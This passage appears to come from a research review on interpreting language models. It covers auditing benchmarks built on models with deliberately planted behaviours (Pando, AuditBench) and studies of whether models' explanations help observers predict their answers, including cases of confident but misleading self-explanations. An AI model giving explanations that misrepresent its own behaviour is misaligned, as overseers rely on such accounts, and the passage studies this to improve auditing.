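Zhong and colleagues argue that failures in Pando are still informative, because tools that can't find a simple rule over ten labelled fields are unlikely to succeed on a real model. The argument is reasonable for rules that a model learns late and narrowly. It is weaker for autoencoders, because a behaviour that was already present when the autoencoder was trained might have its own feature, while a newly planted rule doesn't. An autoencoder could therefore do better on a real model than in Pando, even if the real model is harder to explain in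 most other ways.

Planting a behaviour can also leave a model with other behaviours that the answer key doesn't cover. In an early version of AuditBench, some models sometimes finished their answer and then wrote the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in about a fifth of the transcripts they checked, traced it to an error in the training data and retrained the affected models. An agent that reported this fault would have scored zero, even though its report was correct.

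Diffing gave most of the strongest results in *The Model Organism Lottery*, but it needs a version of the model without the behaviour. The developer of a planted-behaviour model always has one. If a behaviour emerged gradually during training, there may be no clean earlier version to compare. An outside auditor may not have access to any earlier version.

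## Studies of whether explanations help predict a model

Most models have no planted rule to compare an explanation with, but anyone can check a prediction of what a model will do. Suppose a model rejects a loan application, and the explanation given is that the applicant's income is too low. A reader would expect the model to accept a similar application with a much higher income, and can run the model to find out. Simulatability studies repeat this check over many cases. A person or another language model can make the predictions, without access to the tested model's internals.

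### How a study works

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used the following procedure:

1. A language model reads a case, such as a description of a patient, and gives a yes-or-no answer and an explanation.
2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same dataset, usually one that differs in one or two features.
3. An observer sees the first case, the model's answer and the second case, and predicts the model's answer to the second case.
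4. The observer predicts again with the explanation added.
5. The researchers run the model on the second case and check both predictions.

The simulatability gain is the observer's accuracy with explanations minus its accuracy without them. An observer that already predicts well has less room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible. They call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain:

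NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters, the observers' accuracy rose from 71.18% to 81.44%. That is a gain of 10.26 points out of a possible 28.82, so NSG is 35.6%. An NSG of 100% means the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative value means they made the predictions worse.

### Results for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five language models acted as observers. All 18 models had a positive average NSG.

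| Model family | Models | Lowest NSG | Highest NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 6 | 11.0% (0.6 billion parameters) | 35.6% (32 billion) |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 17.5% (1 billion) | 36.5% (4 billion) |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 32.8% (GPT-5 nano) | 34.7% (GPT-5.2) |
| Claude 4.5 | 3 | 26.8% (Haiku) | 33.8% (Sonnet) |
| Gemini 3 | 2 | 28.4% (Pro) | 30.8% (Flash) |

Larger Qwen models always scored higher than smaller ones, but size didn't help consistently in the other families. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 28.4%, below the smaller Sonnet.

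NSG varied more between subjects than among the better models. Average NSG was 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where all four Gemma models had negative scores. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve.

For 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, but the count includes cases that the observers would have got wrong without the explanation. Some errors also occur because models answer the same question differently on different runs. Even an observer that always predicted the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of only 77.8% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

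NSG also depends on which model is the observer. Accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9% with Qwen as the observer, an NSG of about 34%, and from 79.4% to 84.2% with Gemini 3 Flash, an NSG of about 23%. Scores from studies with different observers therefore aren't comparable. The rankings of the 18 models were still broadly similar across observers, with a concordance of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Explanations that help with the task

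An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers without revealing anything particular to that model. Suppose a model says that 91 is not prime and explains that 91 is 7 times 13. The observer must then predict how the model will answer when asked whether 91 is divisible by 7. The explanation gives the observer the correct answer, and any competent model would give the same one, so a textbook would have helped just as much.

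A test on one model can't distinguish this kind of help from information about the model, for the same reason that it can't detect a method that always returns "x₁". Researchers can distinguish them better by swapping explanations between models. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the first case. They did this for up to three of the best models in each family.

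| Model family | NSG, own explanations | NSG, other families' explanations | Advantage of own, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped predict it more than another model's explanations did, and all the differences were statistically significant. But roughly nine tenths of the gain remained when a different model wrote the explanation.

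Not all of that shared gain comes from help with the task. If two models rely on the same features, their explanations can be swapped and still be right, so the swap matters when the models rely on different features. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet also cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. In the second case, the employee had been there longer and had more education, and the two models gave different answers. All five observers predicted the explained model's answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

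Hong and Roth ran a similar control in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026). Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The observer, GPT-5 mini, saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to another question about the same passage. Showing the observer Llama's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 24.0 percentage points for Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for Mistral and Qwen. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task and a smaller part is specific to the model.

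The gap of 5.8 points overstates the specific part, because it also changes which model the observer has to predict. Mistral's reasoning actually helped more with predicting Llama and Qwen than with predicting Mistral. Comparing the numbers within each row below avoids this problem:

| Model to predict | Llama's reasoning | Mistral's reasoning | Qwen's reasoning | Own minus average of the others |
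|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 19.0 | 22.8 | 3.1 |
| Mistral | 16.3 | 18.4 | 17.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen | 20.1 | 21.8 | 22.3 | 1.3 |

The advantage of a model's own reasoning is then only 1 to 3 points, and about nine tenths of the gain again remains after the swap.

Help with the task was especially valuable here because the observer's prompt didn't include the passage. One question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and without an explanation the observer guessed 1890. Given the model's reasoning that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would call the question unanswerable. But anyone who had read the passage could have supplied the same hint.

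### Observers who don't need the explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that observers can often score well by solving the task themselves. Four language models served as the observers and predicted the outputs of text classifiers on tasks such as identifying someone's profession from a short biography. The classifier was right on half of the test texts and wrong on the other half, so an observer that always gave the true label would score 50%.

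Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, one observer predicted the classifier's outputs with over 70% accuracy on several datasets, without having seen any of them. The classifier was right on half of the texts, so even if the observer matched it on all of those, it must also have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). The two models probably misclassified some of the same ambiguous texts in the same way.

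Adding explanations changed few predictions. To tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one method described the "dentist" class with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another used "Professor" and "Ph.D.". The average score was 71.2% with both methods. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where the observers found it harder to guess the label directly.

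Hiding the class names prevents this shortcut but creates another. If the classes are called Class 0 and Class 1, the observer has to work out which is which from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues added a sham method that names the predicted class, so the observer learns that Class 0 means "surgeon". It beat every real method of the same type, although it revealed nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including a sham like this in any test with hidden class names, and using more texts that the classifier gets wrong.

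The observers in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering. Stronger observers might make better use of an explanation, but they also need it less. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models explained unusual behaviours and mistakes on open-ended prompts to five observers, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations from two Qwen models didn't help any observer. After these models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. The large gains that Mayne and colleagues found for yes-or-no questions about tables of features may therefore not extend to open-ended conversation.

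### Human observers

Hong and Roth tested people as well as language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026). They asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanation of an earlier answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance.

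Some explanations were convincing but irrelevant to the follow-up question. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how an explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

Language-model observers gained far more, about 30 points for the weaker observer and 15 for the stronger one. Part of this gain may come from the observers being more willing to guess when they had explanations. Without explanations, the weaker observer scored 40.5% on one type of follow-up question, worse than a coin toss. Hong and Roth separately recorded how often each observer made a guess.

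On the questions that people also answered, the language model matched the person's prediction only about 60% of the time, while random guessing would match half the time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses simulatability with a trained model to estimate how useful explanations are to people. It cites earlier work that found a positive correlation between the two, but the January results suggest rechecking the correlation for each new kind of explanation.

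### How the form of an explanation matters

In their June study, Hong and Roth also compared six forms of explanation. The models themselves wrote two of them: step-by-step reasoning before the answer and reasons after it. The other four started from a feature attribution method that removes parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer. In three of these, a fixed template named the most important sentence, the most important word, or both. In the fourth, another language model rewrote this information as fluent prose. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in points.

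| Form of explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Sentence, template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence and word, template | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Reasons given afterwards | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Fluent rewriting | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Word, template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The six forms ranked in the same order for all three models, though this is a small group. The order also stayed the same for Llama when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini as the observer, but the sizes of the gains were less stable. The sentence template's gain fell from 16.9 points to 3.9.

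Naming a sentence probably works better than naming a word because it gives the observer more information about the hidden passage. The choice of sentence also mattered, since a random sentence raised accuracy for Llama by only 4.5 points. But the amount of information can't explain everything, because the template with both a sentence and a word contains everything in the sentence template, yet raised accuracy for Llama by only about half as much. The observer must have reacted to the wording or the emphasis on one word.

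Step-by-step reasoning isn't consistently better across studies. In the January study, which used general-knowledge questions without a passage, it did slightly worse than reasons given afterwards, with average gains of 30.2 and 31.5 points for the weaker observer. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' final explanations were more useful than their raw reasoning, which was over five times as long. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped more in the June study because it often revealed whether the passage answered a question.

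Asking for reasons in a fixed format makes them easier to check. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, asked models to name the three factors that most influenced a decision, then changed the inputs to measure each factor's effect. When models named the factors freely, repeating the same question changed the wording in about 90% of the three positions. Having them choose from a fixed list cut this to about 24%.

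Consistent reasons could still be incomplete. When models matched clients with financial advisors, 57.6% of responses left out a factor that affected the decision more than the weakest one named. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose factors that were enough to preserve its decision, and the share of its responses that left out a stronger factor fell from 76% to 40%. More reasoning didn't steadily improve the order in which it listed the factors. Four of the study's eight models are GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning, so the study provides less evidence about model families than eight distinct models would.

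### Reasoning that carries over between models

When the aim is to learn about a problem, it helps if an explanation works for many models. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave one model's reasoning to other models and measured how often they reached the same answer. Another model first removed any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning. On medical calculations, sharing reasoning raised agreement among five models from 25% to as much as 66%.

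The models also agreed more often on wrong answers. The 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS got 45% of the calculations right with no written reasoning, but only 24% when given reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. GPT-OSS's reasoning raised the accuracy of OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 24% to 44%. Agreement is therefore a poor sign of correctness. After a small DeepSeek model was trained with reinforcement learning on the medical questions, the agreement produced by its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, but the accuracy of the models that read it stayed at about 30%.

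An explanation that carries over to other models can also be a poor guide to the model that wrote it. Suppose a model states the right formula for a drug dose but gets the dose wrong because it confuses two units. Its explanation would help other models calculate the dose, but it wouldn't help anyone predict the first model's next mistake. To do that, an observer needs to know that the model confuses the units, and other models may not share that confusion. A high score after swapping explanations is therefore encouraging for someone studying drug doses but should worry someone auditing the model.

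### Whether a model explains itself best

The small advantage of a model's own explanations might come from privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about itself that an outsider can't get from its inputs and outputs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Binder, Chua and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model predicted its behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour.

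In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first posted in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to predict the results of experiments on a fixed copy of Qwen 3. In one task, Qwen answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explaining model predicted how Qwen's answer would change without the hint. In the other, it predicted the effect of replacing some of Qwen's activations with those from a different sentence. The table shows how often the whole prediction was right.

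| Explaining model | Removing the hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, trained to explain | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1, trained to explain | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 3, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Qwen explained itself much better than Llama did, but only after training. Without training, Qwen rarely predicted that the hint had any effect. Asking a model for an explanation may not bring out whatever information its internals contain about its own behaviour.

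The advantage may come from similarity instead of self-knowledge. When Li and colleagues trained models to describe internal features of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.1 scored 76.2 out of 100, two closely related models scored 77.0 and 77.1, and Qwen scored 70.3. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar objection to the experiment by Binder, Chua and colleagues, that models predict similar models better and every model is most similar to itself. According to the paper, a model does benefit from access to its own learned concepts, but the paper doesn't present this as evidence that the model is aware of its own processing.

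Another test concerns sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), a model writes a sentence and judges whether its own temperature was high or low, while other models judge from the same prompt and sentence. If the writer has self-knowledge, it should judge more accurately than the others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models' temperatures.

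Evidence from training gives more support to the idea that models have self-knowledge. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), models learned to explain themselves from a fixed set of examples while their behaviour gradually changed. Their explanations matched the new behaviour better than the examples did, even though nothing in the training described the change.

Given these results, the advantage of 2 to 4 points that Mayne and colleagues found could come from self-knowledge or from similarity between models. They swapped in explanations only from other model families, so a model's own explanation also came from the most similar model in the comparison. Swapping explanations between closely related models, such as two versions of the same Llama model, would help to separate the two possibilities.
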